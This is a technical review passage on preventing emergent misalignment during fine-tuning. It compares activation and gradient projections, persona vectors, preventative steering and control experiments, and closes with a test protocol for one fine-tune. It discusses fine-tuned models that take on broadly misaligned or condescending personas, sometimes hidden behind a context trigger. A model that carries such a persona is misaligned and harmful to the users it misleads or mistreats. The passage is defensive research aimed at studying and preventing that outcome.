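In models trained on insecure code, the PCA version of CAFT reduced misaligned answers 18-fold for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and 6-fold for Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct. The SAE version reduced them less. To check whether CAFT just made the models learn less, kh4dien and colleagues trained other models without it on fewer insecure examples. The CAFT models were much less misaligned than those that wrote vulnerable code at the same rate.

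In CAFT, directions chosen by a person also worked better than random or top-ranked ones. GRASP may therefore choose a poor direction, since it blocks the largest one without requiring anyone to inspect it. The result may not carry over, though, because GRASP ranks directions of weight change and CAFT ranks directions of activation.

The researchers also built two multiple-choice tasks in which a misleading cue matched the right answer in every training example and the wrong answer in the test set. In one, the model had to choose the grammatically correct pronoun and ignore the link between gender and profession. In the other, it saw two questions at once and had to ignore one. Models trained with ordinary fine-tuning followed the cue in the pronoun task and in most versions of the two-question task, while CAFT raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases. On these tasks, SAE directions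 worked better than PCA directions.

CAFT failed when the two questions concerned subject–verb agreement and pronouns, because the researchers couldn't find separate directions for such closely related ideas. They also warn that a model might bypass the projection or learn another unwanted generalisation that nobody anticipated.

### Preventative steering and the choice of zero

Chen and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors in 2025, prevent unwanted traits with preventative steering, which adds the trait's direction to the activations during fine-tuning and stops adding it afterwards. Since the model already shows the trait while it trains, it can fit the data without changing its weights much to produce more of it.

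They suspected that CAFT sometimes works the same way. For the traits they call evil and sycophancy, the original model's activations had a negative component along the trait direction. Deleting that component raises it to zero, which pushes the model towards the trait.

For example, suppose the component along the trait direction starts at −3, and +1 would fit the training data best. The table shows what happens if training moves the component as close to +1 as it can.

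| Intervention during training | Starting value seen by later layers | Gap to +1 | Value after training, without the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3 | 4 | +1 |
| Add 4 | +1 | 0 | −3 |
| Set to zero | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Subtract 4 | −7 | 8 | +5 |

Setting the component to zero removes three quarters of the gap. Training can't close the rest along this direction, though it might along others. The benefit depends on the component's starting value. If it had started at +0.5, setting it to zero would have widened the gap from 0.5 to 1 and increased the training pressure to produce the trait in another way.

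CAFT's developers accept that zero has no special meaning in the residual stream. Fixing the component at any constant would stop it from carrying information and stop gradients from flowing through it. But the choice of constant still affects how the model behaves during training, and therefore what it still has to learn.

### Separating the forward effect from the gradient effect

The CAFT researchers then tested the two effects separately. Write sg(x) for a quantity that has its normal value in the forward pass but that the backward pass treats as a constant. The two variants amount to

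forward only: h − sg(QQᵀh)

gradient only: Ph + sg(QQᵀh)

The forward-only variant deletes the directions from the activations but lets gradients flow as usual. The gradient-only variant leaves the activations at h and projects the error signal.

They ran this test on the same Qwen and Mistral models, using the PCA directions. In one model, the forward-only variant did almost as well as full CAFT, as Chen and colleagues' explanation predicts. In the other, it didn't reduce misalignment at all, while the gradient-only variant recovered most of CAFT's benefit. The researchers don't know why one effect dominates in a given model.

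So the steering explanation may be correct for one model, but it can't be the whole account. Setting the same directions to zero in each model before any fine-tuning could provide further evidence. If the explanation is right, this should make the answers more misaligned in the model where the forward-only variant worked.

The two effects also require different information. Blocking gradients can help only if fine-tuning would otherwise use the blocked directions, but preventative steering can work with any direction that produces similar behaviour, even one that fine-tuning would never have changed.

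### A wider comparison

Most of these experiments test whether a model can learn something narrow, such as writing insecure code, without generalising from it. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out that a method could score well on such a test by limiting all generalisation. They built nine tests in which the wanted trait should generalise. In one, a model trained on dangerous sports advice translated into French had to learn to answer in French on every subject without becoming misaligned.

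Averaged over the nine tests, CAFT gave a worse trade-off than preventative steering or inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting means requesting the bad behaviour in the training prompt so that the model needn't adopt it by default. Results varied widely between tests, and the confidence intervals on the averages are wide. The comparison slightly favours the other two methods, because Riché and colleagues tried several versions of each in the emergent misalignment tests and kept the best.

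Preventative steering may have side effects that these tests don't measure. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) notes that the original work favoured the method because it preserved capabilities, but didn't evaluate whether the models still refused harmful requests. Neither comparison includes a method that projects weight gradients, so neither shows how GRASP ranks against these methods.

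### Nadaf's activation and gradient projections

Nadaf removed his persona subspace from either the activations or the weight gradients while fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad advice. In the activation runs, he removed a rank-4 subspace at each of layers 18, 24 and 30 on every training forward pass. In the gradient runs, he trained only the two kinds of matrix that write into the residual stream and removed the persona directions from their weight gradients.

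Narrow adherence in the table is the share of answers in the training domain that show the trained bad behaviour.

| Run | Broadly misaligned answers | Narrow adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Activation runs: no projection | 27.7% | 0.902 |
| Persona subspace removed | 0.0% | 0.000 |
| Random subspace removed | 27.5% | not given |
| Gradient runs: no projection | 26.7% | 0.902 |
| Persona subspace removed | 26.6% | 0.819 |
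| Only the persona part of the gradient kept | 11.5% | 0.507 |

The activation result is strong. In 2,100 answers over three random seeds, the model gave no misaligned answers in any of the 83 groups of test questions. Coherence also rose from 85.9 to 96.3 out of 100, so the projection didn't succeed by making the answers unreadable. However, the random subspace had the same rank as the persona subspace but may have carried much less of the model's activity, and Nadaf didn't run a control that removed an equal amount of activity.

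The model also failed to learn the bad advice it was trained on. Before the experiment, Nadaf had required adherence to stay within five points of its original value, but it fell to zero. The judge's alignment score determines both measures, so anything that makes all the answers more aligned also lowers adherence, and the drop isn't independent evidence of damage. Giving reckless advice in one domain may itself be part of the persona, but the result doesn't separate a narrow habit from a broad one.

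Other methods that project activations have preserved the narrow behaviour. Models trained with CAFT still wrote insecure code, which a judge can score for vulnerabilities without considering the model's character. In Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' medical experiment, CAFT-time raised adherence to the flawed advice while halving broad misalignment. Nadaf's projection may have removed more of what the model needs, or his measure may have separated the narrow behaviour from broad misalignment less well.

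### Why the same subspace did nothing in the weight gradient

Nadaf's null result is less surprising given what a weight-gradient projection leaves free. Let u be a persona direction and let W be a matrix that writes into the stream. For a hidden input s, W writes an amount

uᵀWs

along u. The projection keeps uᵀW fixed but not s. Earlier layers can change s by writing along directions that the projection allows, and the pretrained part of W then writes more along u. An activation projection deletes that output at the chosen layers, however the model produced it.

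The blocked directions also accounted for very little of the weight change from fine-tuning. In a separate test on published misaligned models, Nadaf found that the persona component made up 0.3% of the weight change. If the gradients during training had a similarly small persona component, the projection removed almost nothing from them.

In the last row of the table, training with only the persona part of the gradient still made 11.5% of answers misaligned. These directions can therefore produce some misalignment when training is restricted to them, but misalignment from ordinary training doesn't depend on them.

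Nadaf had slightly more success blocking the write core, his name for the subspace he took from actual weight changes. He confirmed that almost no weight change remained in that subspace, so leakage can't explain why the rate of misaligned answers barely fell.

### Removing a persona and steering away from it

In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt tested related interventions on other Qwen models. They found the persona direction by averaging activations on labelled answers, the method also used for v-ref.

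In a 32-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice, deleting this direction while the finished model answered questions reduced misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%. Deleting a random direction, or the persona direction from a model trained on insecure code, left the rate near 22%. The direction that carries misalignment can therefore depend on the training data, even within one family of models.

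Deleting the persona direction during training also reduced misalignment. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code with LoRA, removing the direction on every forward pass, then tested the model without the projection. Among coherent answers in prose, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they removed a random direction instead. The rate of insecure code was similar in the two runs, at 8.0% and 10.4% respectively. Each result comes from a single training run.

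Steering away from the persona during training had the opposite effect. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice while subtracting a multiple of the persona direction from its activations. They then tested the model without the subtraction.

| Intervention during training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 24.2% |
| Persona direction subtracted | 49.7% |
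| Random direction subtracted | 15.5% to 19.4% |

The first two figures are averages over three runs. The first run had the highest final rate, 51.2%. A weaker subtraction in that run gave 37.8%, so the effect grew with the strength of the steering.

This matches the last row of the earlier example. Subtraction widens the gap between the model and its data, so training compensates, and the compensation remains when the steering stops. A projection fixes the component at zero, so training can't compensate along that direction, whatever the weights add there.

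Drake and Eberstadt argue more broadly that removing the persona works when it is a shortcut to a task that doesn't look harmful, such as writing insecure code, but can backfire when the training text is openly harmful. Nadaf's experiment counts against this, because his projection prevented misalignment from openly bad advice. A simpler explanation for the different results is the type of operation, projection or subtraction, though the experiments also differed in model size and in whether they used LoRA. Testing both operations on the same model and data would distinguish between these explanations.

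### Testing explanations for the conflicting gradient results

GRASP eliminated misalignment by projecting weight gradients, but Nadaf's gradient projection had no effect. Each row of the table uses different models and tests, so rates can only be compared within a row.

| Experiment | Source of the direction | Where it was blocked | Change in misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRASP, insecure code | Weight change in the same task | Weight gradients | 4.0% to 0.0% |
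| v-ref, insecure code, two epochs | Activations on labelled answers | Weight gradients | 4.0% to 3.3% |
| CAFT, gradient only | Activation changes after fine-tuning | Activation gradients | Most of CAFT's benefit in one model |
| Nadaf, persona subspace | Activations before fine-tuning | Weight gradients | 26.7% to 26.6% |
| Nadaf, write core | Weight changes in three other fine-tunes | Weight changes | 22.6% to 20.9% |

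The comparison between GRASP and v-ref is the most useful for judging whether the source of the direction matters, because both used the same model, data and type of projection. v-ref took its direction from activations and had lost most of its effect by the second epoch. A direction from activations therefore gave little lasting protection in GRASP's setting, much as in Nadaf's.

The share of the weight change that each method blocked supports the same conclusion. The top singular pair that Gilligan-Lee and colleagues blocked accounted for most of an average weight change in their medical model, while Nadaf's persona component accounted for almost none of the weight change in his model. Blocking most of the change forces training toward a different solution, but blocking a small part barely affects it.

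Directions from activations can still be used to block gradients. The gradient-only version of CAFT did this successfully in one model, projecting the error signal inside the network instead of the finished weight gradients. This suggests that a direction works best in the space where researchers found it. Many different weight changes can produce the representation that an activation direction specifies, whereas a singular pair from a weight change specifies part of the change that training made.

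CAFT-time fits this pattern. It applied GRASP's weight-derived directions to the activations and reduced medical misalignment less than GRASP did, but the difference was too small to be strong evidence.

The write core fits less well. It was derived from weight changes and used to block weight changes, yet it had only a small effect on the model's answers. Because it came from three other models, it may have missed much of how the new fine-tune changed the weights. GRASP instead takes its directions from an earlier run on the same data.

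GRASP trained and constrained all seven types of matrix in every block. Nadaf's activation runs also trained seven types, but his gradient runs trained only two, which makes his activation and gradient results hard to compare directly. Training only two types doesn't explain the null result, because the unprojected gradient run trained the same two and still produced a misaligned model. Freezing the other five should also have left fewer ways for training to get around the projection.

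It could still have reduced the benefit of the write core. Nadaf's constraint applied to matrices that write into the residual stream, whereas GRASP also restricted the matrices that read from it. If a persona depends on new responses to the input as well as new outputs, constraining both kinds of matrices should work better. No experiment has varied which matrices are constrained while keeping the directions and data the same.

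GRASP's strongest result came from a 32-billion-parameter coding model trained on insecure code. Only 4.0% of that model's coherent answers were misaligned to begin with. Nadaf's null result came from a smaller general model that had a far higher rate of misaligned answers after training on bad advice. Strong misalignment may be harder to prevent because it can develop along more directions.

Drake and Eberstadt's measurements give this idea some support. They took the weight change from a full fine-tune on bad medical advice and kept only its largest singular directions. Misalignment rose steadily as they kept more directions, so no single one accounted for it. With insecure code, LoRA misaligned their 32-billion-parameter model most at rank one (10.4% of answers) and least at rank 64 (1.3%). A rank-one projection should therefore suit insecure code better than openly bad advice.

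GRASP reduced misalignment from bad medical advice, but in a much smaller model that gave few misaligned answers to begin with, so it is unclear whether it would work in a model like Nadaf's. The dataset can't explain why v-ref lost most of its effect in the experiment where GRASP succeeded.

The evidence therefore favours the source of the direction as the main explanation, though the model and dataset may also contribute. The most direct test would apply GRASP to Nadaf's model, using the top singular pairs from an ordinary fine-tune on the same bad advice. It would compare this with projecting his persona subspace out of the weight gradients, out of the activation gradients alone, and through the full activation projection, with the same seven types of matrix trainable each time. Recording how much of the gradient each projection removes would show whether a null result occurred because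 the model learned the behaviour in another way or because the projection hardly restricted its training.

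## Testing whether the trained model keeps the features apart

A projected model that gives few misaligned answers may have learned the task without the persona. It may also have learned both but show the persona only in some contexts, or it may have learned less overall. The tests below go from the weakest evidence to the strongest: comparing directions, intervening on them, looking for a feature that an edit has hidden, and training the model further without the constraint.

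### Comparing directions and subspaces

The test that takes the least compute compares the direction of the unwanted feature with directions for the task or for other features, without generating any answers. Two single directions can be compared by their cosine. For two k-dimensional subspaces, there are k principal angles. The smallest is the angle between the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace. The next is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to that pair, and so on. If the columns of U and V are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, the singular values of UᵀV are the cosines of these angles.

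Nadaf measures overlap by averaging the squared cosines:

overlap = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θₖ) / k

The result is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. It extends the c² rule to subspaces because it equals the average fraction of squared length that directions in one subspace lose when the other is projected out.

A unit vector's squared components along d perpendicular axes add up to 1, so k randomly oriented perpendicular axes capture k/d of its squared length on average. For two rank-4 subspaces of a 5,120-dimensional activation space, the overlap expected by chance is therefore 4/5,120, or about 0.00078.

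The persona subspaces that Nadaf extracted for medicine, finance, sports and code have an average overlap of 0.513, about 657 times the chance level. To test whether a "persona" is just a writing style or a subject, he combined each contrast's four subspaces into a shared core of rank 8 and compared the cores.

| Contrast | Overlap between domains | Approximate angle between domains | Overlap with the persona core |
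|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 0.513 | 45° | – |
| Style | 0.801 | 25° | 0.182 |
| Topic | 0.455 | 50° | 0.097 |

Style overlaps between domains more than persona does, because formal and casual language differ in much the same way across subjects. A high overlap between domains therefore doesn't make a feature special. The last column is more useful because it shows that about 82% of the persona core lies outside the style core. Nadaf decided beforehand to treat the persona as distinct only if the overlap between the two cores was below 0.30 and less than half the persona's overlap between domains.

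The overlap of 0.182 at rank 8 is an average of eight squared cosines. They add up to 1.46, and Nadaf reports that only the largest one or two are appreciable. So one or two persona directions must lie largely inside the style core, and the others almost entirely outside it. Projecting out the whole persona core would also remove some style.

Random subspaces can also be too easy a baseline. In a separate comparison, Nadaf measured how similar the activation shifts were in three misaligned models, after subtracting a component common to all three. Their similarity was 0.90, against a theoretical chance level of 0.014. But the same calculation on random weight changes of matching size gave 0.11, because the subtraction leaves the results correlated. The finding still holds, but the appropriate baseline is about eight times the theoretical one.

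Overlap is also symmetric, but effects on behaviour may not be. Training on bad financial advice raised Nadaf's misalignment score on medical questions by 51 nats (units of log-probability), but training on bad medical advice raised it on financial questions by only 11 nats.

### Perpendicular directions with the same effect

A cosine of zero between two directions doesn't establish that a model uses them independently. In an extreme example, a 2024 experiment on a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen chat model started with a vector of length 7 that made the model answer in Python code when added to the activations at layer 8. The experiment then used gradient descent to search for another vector with the same effect on layer 16, projecting after each step to keep it perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Repeating the search produced more than 800 mutually perpendicular vectors that made the model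 write code.

One objection is that the vectors may all have a small component along a single code direction d. The squared cosines between d and any set of mutually perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1, so 800 such vectors can each have a cosine of about 0.035 with d. The new vectors were about 20 long, so each would have a component of 0.7 along d. The original vector would have the same component if its cosine with d were 0.1. A single direction could therefore account for all the vectors if a component of 0.7 is enough to trigger code.

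The follow-up checks only partly support this explanation. Some of the new vectors stopped producing code when they were shortened to length 7, which would reduce the component to about 0.25. However, averaging should preserve the vectors' shared component, and the average of the first 20 produced code only after it was lengthened again. The vectors are also unusually long, so they may push the model into states it never reaches by itself. Looking for the vectors in the model's activations while it writes code on request would help to test this.

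Under any of these explanations, projecting out one of the vectors would do little to prevent code. If they share a code direction, removing a vector that has a cosine of 0.035 with that direction takes away about 0.1% of the direction's squared length.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) gives a general reason why different vectors can have the same effect. To first order, adding v to the activations changes the output by Jv, where J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the activations. If Jv₀ = 0, then adding v + v₀ changes the output by the same amount as adding v. For example, if later layers use only the first coordinate, adding (1, 2) has the same effect as adding (1, −2), although the cosine similarity of the two vectors is −0.6.

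Venkatesh and Kurapath extracted two vectors for each of five traits, such as formality and politeness, in two language models. One was the mean difference between contrasting prompts, and the other was the main direction of variation. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the trait scores they produced differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. This is evidence of equivalence only if both vectors clearly changed the trait, since two ineffective vectors would also give similar scores. In another test, Venkatesh and Kurapath added random perpendicular vectors to the original one and found little change. That is weaker evidence, because the original vector was still present in full.

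Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) likewise find in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that changing one direction can affect another perpendicular to it, so they define independence by the effects of interventions.

### Adding and removing a direction

We can test what a direction does by intervening on it. If the direction carries only the unwanted trait, adding it should produce the trait, and removing it should reduce the trait without hurting task performance.

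Nadaf added the leading persona direction to the activations of a model he had never fine-tuned. He did this at three layers and expressed the length of the added vector as a fraction of the typical activation length at each layer. As a control, he added a random vector of the same length.

| Dose | Misaligned answers, persona direction | Coherent answers, persona direction | Misaligned answers, random vector |
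|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% |
| 0.15 | 0.3% | 100% | 0.0% |
| 0.20 | 5.6% | 100% | 0.0% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 100% | 0.0% |
| 0.30 | 45.4% | 98.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.50 | 5.4% | 4.7% | 1.6% |

At a dose of 0.30, the model gave misaligned answers more often than a model fine-tuned on bad advice, whose rate on the same questions was 27.7%. The first model's rate fell at 0.50 because it had mostly stopped writing coherent text, and 87% of its coherent answers were misaligned.

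The steady rise up to 0.30 is good evidence that the direction can cause broad misalignment. It doesn't establish that fine-tuning causes misalignment through that direction, so Nadaf also removed the persona subspace from a published misaligned model while it generated answers. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.9% to 17.7%, a reduction of about a third (confidence interval 17% to 52%). Removing a random subspace left the rate at 28.2%.

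The remaining misalignment may come from other directions, or the removal may have been too limited, since it covered only three of the model's 48 layers. Nadaf cites an experiment by Soligo and colleagues in which removing a direction at one layer reduced misalignment from 17% to 4%, while removing it at every layer reduced misalignment to 0.25%. Their direction came from a misaligned model, which may also have made removing it more effective.

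Nadaf doesn't report how removal after training affected the narrow task, so this result covers only half of what separation requires. He did test for selective effects in another experiment, comparing a model's general disposition to be misaligned with its ability to portray a bad character on request. He found a direction for each in the untouched model and projected the portrayal direction out of the disposition direction. Between 98.6% and 99.4% of the latter remained, so the two were almost perpendicular.

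But removing the remaining disposition direction from the model's weights wasn't selective. It lowered the score for misaligned answers by 0.23 nats and the score for portraying bad characters by 0.46. The test could detect a selective effect, because removing the leading portrayal direction lowered the portrayal score by 0.80 and the misalignment score by only 0.05. The small effects leave a wide margin of error, which grouping the results by prompt widens further. The test therefore found no separation, but the results are too imprecise to rule it out.

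A second weight edit had even less effect. Nadaf subtracted the persona component from the weight changes of three misaligned models. Fine-tuning had raised their misalignment scores by about 30 nats, and the edit lowered them by at most 0.15. In two of the three models, the narrow task score fell further than the misalignment score. The component made up only 0.3% of the total weight change, so a small effect is unsurprising.

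### Features that survive an edit

A model can stop showing a trait without losing the ability to produce it. A linear probe may still detect the trait in the activations, but it can't show whether the trait would affect an answer under other conditions. Nadaf therefore proposes a reconstitution test, which measures how hard it is to bring the behaviour back:

1. Project the persona subspace out of six weight matrices, two at each of three layers.
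2. Add the persona direction back to the activations in increasing doses.
3. Find the first dose that raises the misalignment score by 4 nats above the model's own starting value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the unedited model.

He reasoned that if the edit had removed the trait, the edited model should need a larger dose or respond less steeply. Both models crossed the threshold at a dose of 0.15, and the edited model's score rose 1.21 times as steeply as the unedited model's. A random direction never reached the threshold. When he extracted the persona subspace again from the edited model, about 97% of it lay inside the subspace he had tried to clear.

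No training took place after the edit, so the weights hadn't relearned what it removed. Each of the model's 48 layers has two matrices that write to the residual stream, and the edit changed six of these 96. The other 90 could still write along the persona directions, and anything earlier layers had written along them stayed in the activations unchanged.

The equal doses are weaker evidence than they appear. The injected vector is added directly to the activations, so editing the matrices that write to them can't block it. Suppose the misalignment score is 40 times the persona strength that later layers read. The unedited model produces a strength of 0.1 without injection, and a perfect edit reduces this to zero. A dose of 0.1 still raises both models' scores by 4 nats. A fixed target of 8 nats would distinguish them, because the unedited model reaches it at a dose of 0.1 and the edited one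 at 0.2. Nadaf tried a fixed target, but no model reached it while remaining coherent.

The test therefore mainly measures whether later layers still respond to the direction. They should still respond after training with a method like GRASP, which is meant to preserve the model's knowledge of the unwanted factor. It would be a problem, however, if the model activated the direction by itself when the context changed.

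Nadaf tested for this by prompting the edited model for bad behaviour without injecting anything. The paper is inconsistent about whether the score rose above the threshold, as the main text says, or rose but stayed below it, as the appendix says. Either way, a single measurement without a series of doses can't establish how easily the behaviour returns. The educational GPT-4.1 models that Dubiński and colleagues tested are clearer evidence that a trigger can matter.

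### Training after the constraint is lifted

A company may keep fine-tuning a model after the projection ends. If the unwanted trait then returns, as it did in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* when researchers removed a penalty, the projection has only postponed the problem.

A model with two weights shows how this can happen. Let t be the strength of a task-only solution and p the strength of a persona, and suppose the persona fits the data twice as efficiently. The loss, including weight decay, is

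½(t + 2p − 1)² + 0.05(t² + p²)

With p held at zero, training reaches t = 0.91. Once the constraint ends, the slope with respect to p is −0.18, so training increases p. The values settle at t = 0.20 and p = 0.39, which means the persona has replaced most of the task-only solution. Without weight decay, t = 1 and p = 0 would fit perfectly, both slopes would be zero, and the model would stay there. The same data can therefore produce a stable or an unstable separation, depending on the training settings.

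For GRASP, the corresponding slope is uᵀGv, the component of the gradient along the blocked pair at the end of training. Measuring it takes only one gradient calculation. A value far from zero means the constraint is still blocking a change that would lower the loss. A value near zero is encouraging but not conclusive, since later training may create a new slope or build the trait elsewhere.

Other evidence also suggests that narrow solutions are hard to reach. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule of one narrow fine-tune to look for alternative solutions. They found no strong run with better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. But they didn't impose a constraint and then remove it, so their result doesn't measure how long a narrow solution lasts.

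The data used for further training can also distort the test. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes training models to be misaligned and then aligned again, over repeated cycles. At first, a few aligned examples seemed to erase the misalignment almost immediately, but much of this effect came from a difference in response length between the datasets. After the researchers matched the lengths, they could repeatedly move the models between misalignment and alignment. A test of stability should therefore use training examples matched in length and format across datasets, or it may measure how the model reacts to those differences instead.

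### Controls

A random subspace of equal rank is often too weak a control, because the model may barely use it. In a 5,120-dimensional space, a random direction carries about 0.02% of an activation's squared length on average. At least one of Nadaf's persona directions had a typical component of 5% or more of the activation's length. That is 0.25% or more of the squared length, at least about 13 times the random direction's share.

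The same problem arises with weights. Nadaf found that the curvature of the untouched model's predictions was about seven times as high in the write core as in a random subspace of equal rank. A small weight change in the write core would therefore disturb the predictions about seven times as much as one of equal size in the random subspace.

A better control for an activation projection would use random combinations of the directions in which ordinary activations vary most. Researchers can choose combinations that are perpendicular to the trait subspace and carry the same share of activity as it does. In informal tests on GPT-2, random vectors drawn to match the variation of real activations had much more effect than uniformly random ones.

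An exact match may be impossible for GRASP. The top singular pair held 60.2% of the variance in the medical fine-tune, so no subspace built from the other pairs can hold as much. Blocking several of those pairs together would come closest.

Repeated runs should vary the random subspace as well as the training seed. Nadaf used three training seeds for his main activation experiment but only one random subspace, so the result doesn't show how much random-subspace controls vary.

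The number of different prompts matters more than the number of answers. If none of 83 independently chosen prompts produces the trait, up to about 3.6% of such prompts could still produce it reliably. Sampling more answers to the same 83 prompts wouldn't lower this limit. Zhang and colleagues used a model's activations before narrow fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers to each prompt would be afterwards, so the choice of prompts can also favour one result. Researchers should therefore set aside the final test prompts before they choose directions, layers or the length of training.

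Finally, the task and the trait need separate measures, which Nadaf's activation experiment lacked. A task with a checkable answer makes this easier.

### A protocol for one fine-tune

Suppose a company fine-tunes a chat model on 5,000 customer-support conversations. The agents solve problems correctly but talk down to customers. After ordinary training, the model also talks down to people who ask about cooking or travel. The company wants to keep the technical skill and stop the condescension from spreading.

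The task score is the percentage of 200 new support requests for which the model gives the known correct fix. The trait score is the percentage of its answers to 200 unrelated questions that are condescending. A judge decides whether each of these answers is condescending without knowing which model wrote it.

The researchers train four versions with five seeds each: an ordinary fine-tune, a GRASP fine-tune, a fine-tune that blocks control directions, and an ordinary fine-tune on polite rewrites of the same conversations. The rewrites match the originals in length and technical content. In practice, having these rewrites would make projection unnecessary, but here they show what successful separation should look like.

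Suppose ordinary training raises the task score from 40% to 80% and the trait score from 1% to 20%. If the trait score had stayed at 1%, the projection would have had nothing to prevent. Checking that ordinary training raises the trait score matters because Nadaf, Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. Before testing the GRASP model, the researchers decide that it must score at least 76% on the task and no more than 3% on the trait.

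1. **Check the direction.** Fine-tune separate models on two halves of the original conversations, and compare their top singular pairs using |u₁·u₂| |v₁·v₂|. Then compare them with the top pair from the polite rewrites. If the two halves match at 0.8 but also match the polite version at 0.8, the pair represents the task or the format at least as much as the condescension, which refutes the claim that GRASP has isolated the trait. If the halves don't match each other, the method hasn't found a stable direction. After training, the leakage ratio should confirm that the weights didn't move along the blocked pair.

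2. **Compare the finished models.** A task score below 76% or a trait score above 3% refutes separation by the standard set in advance. So does a pattern in which both gains shrink by the same proportion. If the control directions lower the trait score to 4% with the same task score, the experiment gives little reason to credit the chosen direction.

3. **Intervene on the traits.** Find an activation direction for condescension by having the GRASP model read identical answers under two descriptions of the speaker. Adding this direction should make answers more condescending while leaving the fixes correct. If it doesn't change the tone at any coherent dose, the researchers need a better direction before continuing. Removing it should leave the task score nearly unchanged. A fall from 78% to 60%, when removing an equally active control subspace leaves the score at 77%, would refute separation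 because the task still depends on the trait's direction.

4. **Change the context.** Put the unrelated questions into the company's support-ticket format, and mention its products or support team in some of them. If the GRASP model is condescending in 15% of these answers and the politely trained model in 2%, the projection has hidden the trait behind a trigger. A separate prompt should ask the model to write dialogue for a condescending character. Failure there would refute the claim that GRASP preserves knowledge of the trait, even if the model is polite everywhere else.

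5. **Lift the constraint.** First, continue training the GRASP model on new polite conversations. If its trait score rises from 2% to 10%, the separation was unstable, because nothing in the new data teaches condescension. Then train fresh copies of the GRASP model and the politely trained model on the original conversations, with no projection. Both will probably become condescending, since the data still rewards it, so the useful measure is how quickly they do. If the politely trained model takes 300 steps to reach a trait score of 10% and the GRASP model takes 50, the GRASP model had retained much of what it needed to show the trait.
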